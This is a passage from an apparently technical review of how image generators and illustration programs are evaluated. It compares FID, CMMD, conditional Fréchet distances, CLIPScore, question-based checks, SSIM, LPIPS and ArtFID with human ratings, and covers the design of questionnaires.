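| GLIDE | 2.56 | 2.96 | 39.80 |
| CogView2 | 2.19 | 3.55 | 29.57 |
| LAFITE | 1.77 | 3.73 | 34.46 |

CogView2 had the best FID but came third for visual quality, and Otani and colleagues saw more artifacts in its pictures than in Stable Diffusion's. GLIDE had the worst FID but came second for visual quality. FID and the workers' ratings of visual quality rank three of the six possible pairs of programs in the same order, which is the number expected by chance, and their rank correlation is 0. FID's rank correlation with the ratings of fit to the text is 0.4, even though FID ignores the text. With only four programs, neither correlation means much.

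The human ranking is more robust than the FID ranking. Workers put the programs in the same order for visual quality on two other prompt sets, DrawBench and PartiPrompts. The FID scores may depend more on the set-up. Segalis and colleagues measured 17.87 on COCO for the same version of Stable Diffusion, so the gap of 2.62 between first and second place could partly reflect the settings or the number of images.

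*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger test from the same year, which covered only visual quality. More than 1,000 paid participants gave 207,000 answers about 41 generators. Each generator was trained on one of four collections of photographs: CIFAR-10, ImageNet, the faces in FFHQ, or bedrooms. Participants saw one picture at a time, either generated or from the training photographs, and said whether it was real or fake. The more often they were wrong, the more realistic the researchers considered the generator.

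Generators with a lower FID did not consistently cause more wrong answers, as they would have if FID agreed with the participants. Diffusion models caused the most wrong answers on three of the four collections, although GANs often had the better FID. On faces, the two types did about equally well with people.

Stein and colleagues found that variety didn't explain the mismatch between FID and people's judgements. FID also reflects the variety of a set, which nobody can judge from one picture at a time, so GANs could have scored better because their pictures were more varied. But when Stein and colleagues measured variety separately, the diffusion models came closer to the variety of the training photographs. They attribute much of the mismatch to Inception-v3, and report that the mismatch disappeared when they computed the Fréchet distance with DINOv2 features instead. This fits the earlier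 finding by Kynkäänniemi and colleagues that a GAN trained with the help of an ImageNet network can get a good FID for visibly distorted faces.

Podell, English and colleagues (2023) introduced a larger successor to Stable Diffusion in *SDXL* and asked users to choose their favourite among pictures from four programs. Users chose SDXL with an extra refinement stage 48.44% of the time, SDXL without it 36.93%, Stable Diffusion 1.5 7.91% and Stable Diffusion 2.1 6.71%. FID did not reflect SDXL's improvement over the earlier versions. Podell and colleagues regard this as further support for the findings of *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), which describes a collection of over 500,000 examples of user preferences, gathered through a web application for generating pictures.

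Overall preference is hard to interpret because it can combine all four of the qualities that matter in an illustration. SDXL's pictures are about 1,024 pixels across, and FID shrinks every picture to 299 pixels, so much of the added detail can't affect the score. Users may well have preferred SDXL's composition too, and FID is poorly suited to measuring framing. The older versions often cut things off at the edge of the picture, such as the head of a cat dressed as Napoleon. Podell and colleagues traced this to the random cropping of training images and changed the training to prevent it.

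Podell and colleagues still used FID to compare small experimental models trained on ImageNet, because Inception-v3 was trained on the same dataset.

### Better and worse pictures from one generator

Comparing pictures from a single generator removes most differences of design and training. Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking FID*, did this with Muse, a program that refines a picture over several rounds. The full process has 24 rounds at low resolution and 8 at high resolution. To make worse pictures for comparison, they stopped after 20 low-resolution rounds and 3 high-resolution rounds.

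Three raters compared the two pictures for each of 1,633 prompts and chose the better-looking one. Both pictures came from the same random starting point, so they showed much the same thing and raters could concentrate on visual quality. The full process won 92.5% of the comparisons and the shortened one 6.9%. Yet the shortened process had the better FID, 18.42 against 21.40, and the better KID. The researchers computed these scores on pictures for COCO captions rather than on the pictures the raters saw, but the vote was so lopsided that this difference probably doesn't explain the contradiction.

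Muse's FID was worse at the last high-resolution round than at any earlier one, even though the pictures had visibly improved. Stable Diffusion's FID followed a less strange pattern, improving while the pictures were still full of noise and worsening only in the last two of 100 steps.

Jayasumana and colleagues also found a kind of damage that FID doesn't measure properly. Heusel and colleagues had damaged the pixels directly, for example with blur or random noise, but Jayasumana's team converted each Muse picture into a grid of codes, replaced about a fifth of the codes at random, and converted the grid back into a picture. The results were visibly distorted, but their FID was 18.02, better than the 21.40 of the undamaged pictures.

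The paper proposes a replacement called CMMD, which uses CLIP features and doesn't reduce a set to a mean and a covariance. It first calculates the similarity of two images with features x and y as exp(−‖x − y‖²/200). This is 1 if the features are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The score is then:

CMMD = 1,000 × (average similarity within the reference set + average similarity within the generated set − 2 × average similarity between the sets)

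Suppose the average similarity is 0.9950 within each set and 0.9946 between them. CMMD is then 1,000 × (0.9950 + 0.9950 − 2 × 0.9946) = 0.8. CMMD would be zero if the pictures were as similar across the two sets as within them.

CMMD agreed with the raters about Muse: its score was 0.721 for the full process and 0.951 for the shortened one. The score rose to 1.190 for the pictures with replaced codes. CMMD also gave consistent results with small sets of images, whereas FID needed more than 20,000, so CMMD may be more practical for collections of drawings. But like FID, it does not take into account which picture belongs to which sentence.

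Jayasumana and colleagues blame FID's failures on both the Inception features and the assumption that features follow a normal distribution. Three statistical tests confirmed that the features of COCO photographs do not. But KID, which doesn't make this assumption, also gave better scores to the worse pictures. That suggests the Inception features were the main cause of the failures. Stein and colleagues' results also suggest this, because for any given feature extractor, the Fréchet distance and the kernel distance used in KID ranked the generators almost identically.

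### Better scores than real photographs

Generators have improved so much since these studies that FID now does little to distinguish them on ImageNet. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* reports an FID of 1.68 between the training set and 50,000 real photographs from outside it. Many recent generators have a lower FID, though people can still tell their pictures from photographs.

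In 2026, Vashist and colleagues compared strong ImageNet generators, using 100,000 pictures from each, and concluded that FID is too saturated to be a reliable benchmark. They list several pairs of generators for which other measures give different results from FID. These measures include the Fréchet distance with DINOv2 features and the team's own Chamfer-Fidelity, which is the average distance from each generated picture to the most similar real one. Lower values are better in every column.

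| Pair | Generator | FID | Fréchet distance, DINOv2 | Chamfer-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drifting-L | 1.24 | 213.14 | 68.96 |
| 1 | iMF-XL/2 | 1.48 | 138.65 | 61.67 |
| 2 | StyleGAN-XL | 2.09 | 318.00 | 76.17 |
| 2 | DiT-XL/2, 250 steps | 1.92 | 108.55 | 58.00 |
| 3 | IMM, 8 steps | 1.69 | 128.80 | 63.62 |
| 3 | JiT-H/16 | 1.65 | 79.93 | 56.58 |

In the first pair, Drifting-L has the better FID but is clearly worse by the other two measures. In the remaining pairs, the FID scores are nearly equal but the scores on the other two measures differ widely. StyleGAN-XL is a GAN and DiT-XL/2 is a diffusion model, so the result for the second pair resembles what Stein and colleagues found with human participants.

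These disagreements are between automatic measures, so they don't prove that people would disagree with FID. The last two columns both depend on DINOv2, so they aren't independent of each other. The best reason to take the disagreements seriously is that DINOv2 features matched people's judgements better than Inception features did in Stein and colleagues' much larger experiment.

### Training a generator to lower the distance

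If FID measured visual quality well, training a generator to lower it should produce better pictures. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* describes a way to do this on a large scale. A reliable FID needs tens of thousands of pictures, but each training step can use only about a thousand. The method therefore keeps a running estimate of the mean and covariance of the generated features. Each new batch of 1,024 pictures contributes 0.1% to the estimate, and the method adjusts the generator according to how those pictures affect the distance.

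This lowered the FID of pMF-B, a small generator that makes each picture in one step, from 3.31 to 0.81. When the program used only the current batch, without the running estimate, FID rose to 3.84.

Vashist and colleagues tested two larger generators trained on the Inception distance, and both scored even lower, with an FID of 0.39 on 100,000 pictures. Judging by the FID of their smaller samples of real ImageNet photographs, 100,000 photographs picked at random from the training set would score about 0.42. By FID, the generated pictures were at least as close to the training set as a random selection from it.

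One of the two was a version of JiT-H, which had an FID of 1.65 before this training. Its Fréchet distance with DINOv2 features rose from 79.93 to 124.22 during the training. Part of that increase may have come from also reducing the number of passes through the network needed to make a picture from 99 to one.

A human test of this kind of training compared visual quality. Seventeen participants cast 2,929 votes, each on two grids of nine pictures from the same ImageNet class. They chose the grid with higher visual fidelity or declared a tie. For all three families of generators tested, they preferred the version with the extra training to the original.

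That result supports training on Fréchet distances, but it is weaker evidence about FID. The generators in the vote were trained with three extractors at once: Inception-v3; SigLIP, which learned to match images with text; and MAE, which learned to fill in missing parts of images. The votes therefore don't show what lowering FID alone would do. The participants also compared generated pictures with real photographs from outside the training set, and even the most successful generator lost to the photographs, although its FID of 0.77 was far better than their 1.68.

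The researchers also compared some versions by eye. The version of pMF-B with an FID of 0.81 looked better than the original, but not the best. Versions trained on newer extractors produced objects with better structure, even though the one trained on SigLIP had an FID of 7.71, worse than before the extra training. As a stress test, the researchers optimised pMF-B much more strongly for FID and the older Inception Score. The pictures had obvious artifacts and unnatural colours, but their FID was 2.09, still better than the original 3.31.

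In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this problem Fréchet hacking. They optimized a single noise pattern, added to every picture from a finished generator, solely to lower FID. The noise was clearly visible, yet it cut FID from 3.31 to 2.56. They also saw the problem during ordinary training. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, one generator's Fréchet distance fell by 29.4% with Inception features but rose by 8.5% with CLIP features.

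Their remedy is to add an extractor that keeps learning during training, so that it can detect differences between real and generated pictures that the fixed extractors miss. For one generator, this lowered FID from 1.00 to 0.79 and the average score on three extractors not used in training from 8.45 to 6.03. Those scores are also Fréchet distances, so they can't show whether people would prefer the pictures.

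*Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* comes closest to testing illustration in an experiment with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The reference set was 60,000 GPT-4o pictures whose stylised look leans towards illustration. The retrained model took on that look, and the content of the prompts is still recognisable in the printed examples. Participants voted only on ImageNet pictures, so there are no human ratings of the stylised ones.

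### When FID tends to follow people

As a rough rule, FID agrees with people's judgements when one generator improves or when damage is obvious. It disagrees more often when comparing strong generators of different kinds. The table compares this rule with the human evidence, including two studies of single generators from earlier sections.

| What people compared | What they judged | Agreement with FID |
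|---|---|---|
| One GAN at 20 stages of training (Sawada and Katsurai) | Visual quality | Fairly good |
| Stable Diffusion before and after training on better captions (Segalis and colleagues) | Fit to the text and absence of major deformities | Yes |
| Three generators before and after training on Fréchet distances (*Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*) | Visual quality | Yes |
| Muse with all its rounds and with fewer (Jayasumana and colleagues) | Visual quality | No |
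| Four generators of different designs (Otani and colleagues) | Visual quality | No better than chance |
| 41 generators, mostly of different designs (Stein and colleagues) | Visual quality | Weak |
| SDXL and older versions of Stable Diffusion (Podell and colleagues) | Overall preference | No |

The rule mostly holds. As with the drawn hands, a single generator tends to improve in every respect during training, and almost any score improves with it. Two generators of different designs can have different strengths, so their ranking can depend on how much weight the score gives each strength.

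Muse is the clearest exception, because the comparison involves only one generator and the shortened process made its pictures visibly worse. Lee and Pak found similar results for Stable Diffusion on COCO, where they linked FID to the variety of the pictures. Perhaps Muse's later rounds made its pictures less varied, but Jayasumana and colleagues didn't test that. A developer can't solve the problem by trusting only large differences in FID, because the gap for Muse was about 3 points in the wrong direction.

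The agreement in the third row of the table is also weaker evidence than it seems. Inception-v3 was one of the three extractors in the training goal, so FID was bound to improve. The stress test and Gao and colleagues' noise pattern show that FID can keep improving under such training while the pictures get worse. FID is therefore least reliable for judging a generator trained to lower it.

Hardly any of this evidence comes from illustrations. Sawada and Katsurai's drawn hands are the only drawings in the table that people judged as a separate group. PartiPrompts includes prompts for illustrations and other art, but Jayasumana and colleagues published only one total for all the prompts, and their reference set consisted of photographs. Otani and colleagues limited their study to natural images and suggest that artwork may need other criteria, such as likability and aesthetics. Asking whether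 an ink drawing looks like a real photo would make little sense.

Only Otani and colleagues asked separately how well the pictures fit the text. Nobody asked about composition, so the votes for SDXL don't show whether people were reacting to the cut-off heads in the older pictures.

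## Which automatic measures check meaning and composition more directly?

FID ignores pairings because its calculation uses neither the sentences nor the original pictures. One remedy is to add them to the Fréchet distance. Another is to score each picture against its own sentence or original instead of comparing sets.

### Adding the sentence to the Fréchet distance

DeVries and colleagues designed the Fréchet Joint Distance (FJD), the measure that rose in their swapping experiments while FID stayed constant. The condition is whatever the generator had to follow, such as a sentence, a box or an original picture. If f is the list of image features and h the list of numbers for the condition, the joined list is:

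z = (f, αh)

FJD is the Fréchet distance between the joined lists of the two sets, with the same formula as FID. The weight α sets how much the condition counts, and α = 0 gives FID. DeVries and colleagues recommend setting α to the average length of the lists f divided by the average length of the lists h, so that picture and condition count about equally. (The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.)

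Suppose half the sentences ask for a dog and half for a cat, and a single number, 1 for a dog or −1 for a cat, describes each sentence and each picture. A generator that always draws the wrong animal still has an FID of zero. The joined lists are (1, α) and (−1, −α) in the reference set, but (−1, α) and (1, −α) in the generated set. FJD is then 4α² for any α up to 1, so it is 1 at α = 0.5 and 4 at α = 1.

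In six comparisons of existing generators, FJD ranked the programs in the same order as FID, despite using extra information. For the three GANs that drew birds from captions, the FJD scores were 16.7, 21.8 and 26.1, and the FID scores were 13.6, 18.4 and 23.3. DeVries and colleagues report other cases in which the two rankings differ.

FJD's main weakness is that one number covers two faults, so a rise can mean worse pictures or worse matches, with α setting the balance between them. It also needs reference pictures paired with the same kind of condition as the generated ones. Captioned photographs meet that requirement, but Korky Paul's pages don't come with photographs of the scenes he drew, so a researcher can't compute FJD for the redrawn mountain with his pages as the reference set.

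### Comparing the pictures expected for each sentence

Koo, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance*, apply a related measure, cFreD, to pictures made from text. For each sentence t, it compares the reference pictures one would expect for that sentence with the generated pictures one would expect:

cFreD = average over t of [‖m₁(t) − m₂(t)‖² + Tr(R₁ + R₂ − 2(R₁R₂)^½)]

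Here m₁(t) and m₂(t) are the mean features for sentence t in the reference set and the generated set, and R₁ and R₂ are the covariances around those means. Usually each sentence has only one reference picture, which is too few for a mean of its own. The calculation therefore treats text and image features as jointly Gaussian, which amounts to predicting the image features from the text features by linear regression. R₁ and R₂ then describe what the text doesn't predict, and the formula becomes:

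cFreD = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr((C₁ − C₂)T⁻¹(C₁ − C₂)ᵀ) + Tr(R₁ + R₂ − 2(R₁R₂)^½)

C₁ and C₂ are the covariances between image and text features in the two sets, and T is the covariance of the text features. For the generator that always draws the wrong animal, C₁ is 1, C₂ is −1 and T is 1, so the middle term is (1 + 1)² = 4. The other terms are zero.

Koo and colleagues take the image features from DINOv2 and the text features from a CLIP-type encoder. They checked the measure against human preferences on three sets of prompts. The table shows the percentage of generator pairs that each measure ranked in the same order as people did. The PartiPrompts figures follow from the published rankings. ImageReward and HPSv2 are networks trained to predict which picture people prefer for a given text. CLIPScore, explained below, measures how well a picture matches its text.

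| Prompts | Sources compared | FID | CLIPScore | cFreD | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPDv2 | 10 | 86.7 | 15.6 | 91.1 | 84.4 | 88.9 |
| PartiPrompts | 4 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| COCO, newer generators | 9 | 41.7 | 47.2 | 66.7 | 80.6 | 80.6 |

Koo and colleagues report main figures of 0.97, 0.73 and 0.33 for cFreD. Recalculating them from the published scores shows that they are squared correlations, so they don't show whether the correlation is positive or negative. CLIPScore has a fairly high figure of 0.63 on HPDv2 even though it ordered only 15.6% of the pairs correctly, because people tended to prefer the pictures with lower CLIPScores.

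The first two rows of the table are weaker evidence than they look. For those prompts, Koo and colleagues used the picture that people liked best as the reference. A popular generator therefore supplies much of the reference set, and any Fréchet distance compares that generator partly with itself. That may be why even FID does so well there. The human ranking on HPDv2 is also odd, because it puts GLIDE first, just ahead of real photographs, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 seventh. Otani and colleagues' workers rated Stable Diffusion 1.4 above GLIDE for both visual quality and fit to the text.

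The COCO row is the fairest test, because the reference pictures were ordinary photographs. cFreD ordered 24 of the 36 pairs correctly, but a random ranking of the nine generators would do at least as well about one time in eight. Koo and colleagues also chose the two networks after trying every combination of 43 image networks and 43 text networks. According to the supplement to *Evaluating Text-to-Image Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance*, correlations on the COCO prompts ranged from about 0 to 0.30 across these combinations, and only the DINOv2 networks did consistently better than the rest.

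cFreD is still the better-founded choice if a researcher wants a single set-level score that responds to the text. But it can't show which picture is wrong, and it misses any distinction that the text encoder or the image features leave out. It also needs more sentences than there are text features, typically several hundred, because otherwise T⁻¹ doesn't exist. A picture book with thirty lines is far too short. A 2026 version of the paper, *Evaluating Text-to-Image and Text-to-Video Synthesis with a Conditional Frechet Distance*, extends the measure to video.

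### CLIPScore

CLIP turns a picture and a text into two lists of numbers, a and b, of equal length. CLIPScore is based on the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Many papers multiply it by 100. The calculation needs no reference set and works on a single drawing, so it can detect when a picture of a harbour is paired with a sentence about a dog.

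It is much less reliable for the details of the sentence. *Perceptual Reality Transformer* (Lin, 2025) gives a constructed example of how a cosine can mislead even when the lists contain the relevant detail. The example compares two texts, but the arithmetic is the same for a text and a picture. Suppose a sentence has a general part of length 1, which covers the animals and setting, and one more number, 0.2, which indicates that the dog is chasing. A correct picture also has 0.2, but its setting is unusual, so the cosine between the general parts is 0.9. A wrong picture has −0.2, because the cat is chasing, but its general part matches perfectly. The wrong picture scores (1 − 0.04)/1.04 = 0.923, which is higher than the correct picture's (0.9 + 0.04)/1.04 = 0.904.

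Lin also tested whether text encoders preserve such distinctions, using sentences that differed in features such as certainty, negation or location. Simple classifiers trained on the encoders' output recovered the distinction 93.5% of the time with MPNet but only 64.0% with CLIP's text encoder, where guessing would give 50%. CLIP's problem therefore probably lies partly in its text encoder and not only in the cosine.

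Koo and colleagues' table may understate how well CLIPScore measures whether a picture matches its sentence, because people voted for the picture they preferred overall, and a plain picture that follows its sentence can lose to a beautiful one that doesn't. Still, on HPDv2 the real photographs had the lowest CLIPScore of all ten sources, and LAFITE, whose training relied on CLIP, had the highest although people liked its pictures least. Koo and colleagues also combined CLIPScore with FID. The weighted sum that worked best on the COCO prompts ordered 60% of pairs correctly there, but only 30% on HPDv2.

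ImageReward and HPSv2 did better on the COCO prompts, but they predict overall preference, so a high score doesn't establish that a picture's meaning is right. Koo and colleagues also warn that such networks may give higher scores to the generators whose pictures they were trained on, and that the networks need new votes as tastes and generators change.

### Finding and counting objects

An object detector labels each object it recognises and draws a box around it. For "a small dog chases a large cat", it can detect one dog and one cat, and the boxes show where each animal is and how much of the page it fills. The detector can't distinguish a chase from two animals running in the same direction.

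The main limitation is that a detector can find only what it was trained to find. DeVries and colleagues point out that such checks need a network trained on the same concepts as the request, which may not exist. Drawings make this harder, since most detectors were trained on photographs.

Zhuang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ViStoryBench*, use a detector to check the number of characters in illustrated stories. If the script asks for E characters and the detector finds D, the picture's score is:

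score = 100 × exp(−|D − E| / E)

The formula adds a tiny number to E to avoid dividing by zero. If the script specifies two characters and the detector finds one or three, the score is 61. If the script specifies ten and the detector finds nine, the score is 90.

Zhuang and colleagues also scored a deliberately useless program that pastes the characters' reference pictures side by side on a canvas. It averaged 89.4, while the best real program reached 76.6. The useless program shows the right number of characters by construction, so most of the missing 10.6 points must come from the detector's errors. Its higher score also shows that a correct count doesn't measure what the characters are doing.

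### Turning a sentence into questions

A vision-language model, which takes pictures and text and answers in text, can check relations that a detector can't. A researcher or a language model first turns the sentence into yes-or-no questions, and the vision-language model answers them for each picture. The score is usually the percentage of answers that agree with the sentence. For "a small dog chases a large cat", the questions and the correct answers for two pictures that don't match it might be as follows.

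| Question | A small dog asleep beside a large cat | A large cat chasing a small dog |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a dog? | Yes | Yes |
| Is there a cat? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the cat larger than the dog? | Yes | Yes |
| Is one animal chasing the other? | No | Yes |
| Is the dog chasing the cat? | No | No |
| Score | 60% | 80% |

The picture that reverses the sentence gets 80%, because most of the questions are about parts that are easy to get right. A researcher can avoid this by accepting a picture only if every answer is yes, or by reporting the scores for questions about relations separately. Adding questions to which the answer should be no, such as "Is the cat chasing the dog?", also helps, because some models tend to output "yes".

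The questions can also cover composition, for instance "Is the hut on the left?" or "Does the edge of the picture cut off either animal?" The answers are only as reliable as the model's ability to judge position, which needs checking on pictures where the right answer is known.

### When the checklist itself is wrong

In Lin's paper, subtitled *What Must an Illustration Preserve?*, the third study shows how a question-based score can mislead. Lin had an image generator illustrate 24 written accounts of what people saw while looking at a flickering light. Each account had three versions of the prompt, which gave 72 matched pictures: the account alone, the account with prose notes on its visible details, and the account with the same notes in structured fields. A small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, then answered 66 questions about visible details for each version of the prompt.

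The model confirmed an average of 92.4% of details for the account alone, 100% with prose notes and 97.9% with structured notes. The 5.6-point gap between the account alone and the structured notes came entirely from two accounts. One mentioned "dark areas", and the model answered that the first picture had none, although they were plainly visible. That account had only one question, so this mistake lowered the average by 100/24 = 4.2 points.

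The other account compared the view to "looking up through a fish-eye lens in a forest", and the question was whether trees were visible. The picture made from the account alone showed no trees and lost a point. But the writer was describing a pattern by analogy and may not have seen any trees. Similarly, with a checklist for "The boy ran like a cheetah", a picture could gain a point for including a real cheetah. A better vision-language model would have fixed the mistake about the dark areas but not the one about the trees.

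The questions also left out everything a still picture can't easily show. The account with the dark areas described them as moving counter-clockwise while the flicker changed speed, but neither detail counted towards the score. Duration and emotion were not scored in any of the accounts. Lin states that the scores are a model's judgements of visible details, not human ratings of whether the experience came across. Nobody has yet asked the people who wrote the accounts whether the pictures match what they saw.

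### Benchmarks for illustrated stories

ViStoryBench combines several of these checks. It contains 80 stories divided into 1,317 shots, each of which is one picture to generate. About half the stories use photographic characters, and the rest use styles such as anime, picture-book cartoons and ink painting. The script for each shot lists the setting, the characters, their actions and the camera framing. Zhuang and colleagues compute 12 measures, including the character count, the similarity of characters to their reference pictures, and consistency of style.

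To check meaning, GPT-4.1 rates each picture from 0 to 4 on the setting, the interaction between characters, individual actions and framing. The program that pastes reference pictures side by side averages 0.57 for setting and 0.80 for interaction, so these two ratings reveal its weakness, which the character count didn't. But it averages 2.21 for framing, a higher score than two of the real programs got. Framing is the only one of the four ratings that directly concerns composition, and apparently the easiest to score well on by accident.

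Some of these measures have been checked against human ratings, but not the ones for meaning. Twenty people rated how consistent characters and settings stayed through a story and how attractive the pictures were. The rank correlation between their ratings and the matching automatic measure was 0.68 for characters, 0.56 for settings and 0.40 for attractiveness. These figures exclude StoryGen, a weak program whose pictures Zhuang and colleagues considered outliers.

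The evidence for the ratings of meaning is indirect. According to the supplement to *ViStoryBench*, GPT-4.1's ratings of the same pictures varied little between runs, with standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.08 points. Its average ratings for 34 entries also correlated at 0.93 with those of another model, Qwen3-VL. But the supplement attributes this partly to similar training data, and models with similar training can make the same mistakes. The ratings matched expert judgement better than CLIP's scores did, but that comparison covered only six shots.

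A newer measure has stronger support. *Evaluating Visual Narrative Coherence in Story Visualization via Diversified Storylines* (2026) describes a vision-language model that jointly judges whether each picture fits its caption and whether the pictures fit one another. On two benchmarks, its rank correlation with human judgments was comparable to people's agreement with each other. That is about as much as one can expect from an automatic measure, though it doesn't score composition separately. *VinaBench* is another benchmark that checks both fit to the text and consistency. Its stories come with notes on the common-sense links between text and picture, which would help with a line like the one where Alice apologises to her mother without mentioning the wedding.

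### Comparing a redrawn picture with its original

When the source is a picture, a measure can compare it with the generated illustration location by location. But a change of style also alters every location, so the measure may score a successful drawing as if it were a damaged photograph.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) is the measure that a change of style upsets most. It compares small windows at the same position in both pictures by brightness, contrast and pattern:

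SSIM = [(2mₐm_b + c₁)(2sₐ_b + c₂)] / [(mₐ² + m_b² + c₁)(sₐ² + s_b² + c₂)]

Here mₐ and m_b are the average brightness of the two windows, sₐ² and s_b² their variances, and sₐ_b the covariance of their pixels. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1. Suppose one window of the mountain photograph shows grass with a standard deviation of 0.20, and the drawing has flat green of the same average brightness. Both s_b² and sₐ_b are zero. With the usual c₂ of 0.0009, the score is 0.0009/0.0409 = 0.02, close to the score for unrelated pictures, even though the drawing has grass in the right place.

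LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares two pictures by their features in a trained network instead of their pixels. At each position in several layers, it takes the difference between the two pictures' features, weights and squares it, and averages the results over the positions. The weights come from human judgements of which of two distorted image patches is closer to an original. Because LPIPS compares the features before averaging, its score changes when a hut moves to another part of the picture. If one feature's grid changes from (4, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 0, 4), the average squared difference is (16 + 0 + 0 + 16)/4 = 8, leaving aside a rescaling step. The pooled averages that FID uses are identical for the two grids.

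LPIPS is less sensitive than SSIM to small changes in pixels, but its features still respond to texture, so a faithful pen drawing can score worse than a photograph with a colour filter. An unchanged photograph scores zero, the best possible result. Comparing each drawing with all the photographs and checking whether its own is the closest reduces this bias, because the change of style affects all the comparisons in much the same way. But the check is coarse, since a drawing with the hut on the wrong side may still be closer to its own photograph than to any other.

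The meaning of an LPIPS score also depends on which images a paper compares. DeVries and colleagues use it to measure how far each output is from the true picture, where lower is better, and how far several outputs for the same input are from each other, where higher means more variety. Pix2pix, which came closest to the true photographs, also had the least varied outputs.

Region overlap, also called intersection over union, depends least on style. A segmentation model marks the hut's pixels in each picture, and the measure divides the area the two regions share by the total area they cover. If the hut is 10 pixels wide and 10 tall and moves 5 pixels to the right, the regions share 50 pixels and cover 150, so the overlap is 0.33. If it stays in the same corner but doubles in width and height, the overlap is 100/400 = 0.25. Once the regions no longer touch, the overlap is zero however far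 the hut has moved, so the distance between their centres is also worth reporting.

Colour and texture don't affect this calculation as long as the segmentation model recognises the drawn hut. If it doesn't, a well-placed hut counts as missing, much as Hicsonmez and colleagues' content classifier probably rejected drawn forests. For a few dozen pictures, a person can outline the regions by hand instead. Even then, faithfully copying an illustrator's large heads and small bodies will lower the overlap.

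ArtFID, Wright and Ommer's score for style transfer, uses LPIPS as its content factor:

ArtFID = (1 + average LPIPS to the originals) × (1 + Fréchet distance to the style images)

Lower scores are better. A set of unchanged photographs with an LPIPS of 0 and a Fréchet distance of 60 would score (1 + 0) × (1 + 60) = 61, while a decent set of redrawn pictures with an LPIPS of 0.5 and a distance of 30 would score (1 + 0.5) × (1 + 30) = 46.5. The product therefore penalises a program that leaves photographs unchanged, which LPIPS alone would reward.

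It hardly penalises the opposite failure, matching the style but losing the composition. LPIPS rarely goes much above 1, so losing the whole composition only about doubles the score, while the style factor can change many times over. If the redrawn pictures in the example were closer to the style images, at a distance of 20, but so unlike the photographs that LPIPS rose to 0.9, the score would improve to 1.9 × 21 = 39.9. A program that returned the artist's own pages would score below about 2, because its style factor would be 1. Wright and Ommer tested only style-transfer methods that try to keep the photograph, so the score's high agreement with online workers doesn't rule this failure out. Reporting the two factors beside the product would make this failure visible.

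## How should a questionnaire about illustrations be designed and analysed?

Researchers judge automatic measures by how well they agree with people's judgments, so a poor questionnaire can mislead them about the measures as well as the pictures. Otani and colleagues surveyed 37 papers on generating images from text and found that readers could seldom tell how good the questionnaires were. Only 20 of the papers had asked people any questions. Of these, 18 stated how many samples people judged, but only four stated how many ratings each sample received, and none reported rater agreement.

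### A separate question for each quality

Questionnaires in 18 of the 20 papers asked about overall quality, and those in 14 asked about fit to the text. It helps to ask about both, because a single overall score would have hidden failures of relevance in MUSIA, a competition in illustrating children's stories. In *Findings of the Shared Task on Multilingual Story Illustration*, Tewari, Malviya and colleagues report that annotators rated each team's pictures as Good, Moderate or Fair for visual quality, relevance to the story, and consistency from one picture to the next. One team's illustrations for 38 English stories earned 36 Good ratings for visual quality but only five for relevance. Another team's pictures for 30 Hindi stories were all rated Good or Moderate for visual quality, but all 30 were rated Fair, the lowest rating, for relevance.

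Readers can't tell from the MUSIA ratings how certain those results are, because Tewari and colleagues don't report how many annotators rated the pictures or how closely they agreed. The scale is also coarse. Its lowest label is "Fair", so a picture that misses a detail can get the same rating as a picture of the wrong scene.

Neither MUSIA nor the GANILLA survey had a question about composition. Other questionnaires merge composition with another quality. In *Alchemist* (2025), professional assessors compared pairs of pictures on four criteria, one of which, aesthetic quality, covered both composition and style. If a program wins on that criterion, nobody can tell whether the assessors liked its framing or its colours.

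The questions people can answer about composition depend on the task. Raters can compare the redrawn mountain with its photograph, but for the dog and the cat they can only judge whether the arrangement works, for example whether the edge of the picture cuts off part of the chase.

The answer options can also mix qualities that the questions keep separate. *Generating Fine Details of Entity Interactions* (2025) describes a five-point scale for fit to the text that defines every point, which is good practice. But a 2 means that some relevant objects are present with severe problems "(e.g., distortion or missing parts)", so a picture with the right objects, badly drawn, could lose points for fit to the text.

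### Whether raters see the sentence or the original

Raters need to know the source sentence to judge whether a picture keeps its meaning. But once they have read "a small dog chases a large cat", they may recognise a chase they would otherwise have missed. To test whether people can understand the picture by itself, a researcher has to hide the sentence.

*ShapeShift* (Misra, Schaldenbrand and Oh, 2025) tests whether people can recognise pictures made by a program that arranges fixed pieces, such as tangram shapes or toys, to depict a named thing. Thirty participants picked what each arrangement showed from four options. They were right 43.75% of the time for the new program and about 32% of the time for two simpler versions. Guessing would give 25%.

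If people who don't recognise a picture guess evenly among the options, the share who do recognise it is (0.4375 − 0.25)/0.75 = 25% for the new program and about 9% for the simpler versions. So the program helped, but most of its arrangements were still hard to recognise. The results depend on which wrong options are offered, since a horse is easier to identify when the other option is a teapot than when it is a donkey. The test doesn't measure whether a picture has the right details or looks good.

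By contrast, Roemmele and colleagues showed raters the whole five-sentence story, with the line to illustrate underlined. The context helps raters judge lines such as Alice's apology, which make little sense alone. Raters saw two pictures and chose "the better visualization of the underlined fragment", or said they couldn't decide. The resulting collection, SceneIllustrations, has 2,990 pairs with two judgements each.

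In 78.1% of responses, raters preferred pictures made from a language model's description of the scene to pictures made from the bare line. This is good evidence that the descriptions helped, but it doesn't show how. The descriptions add details such as the wedding dress on the closet door, so raters may have found the pictures truer to the story or just more detailed.

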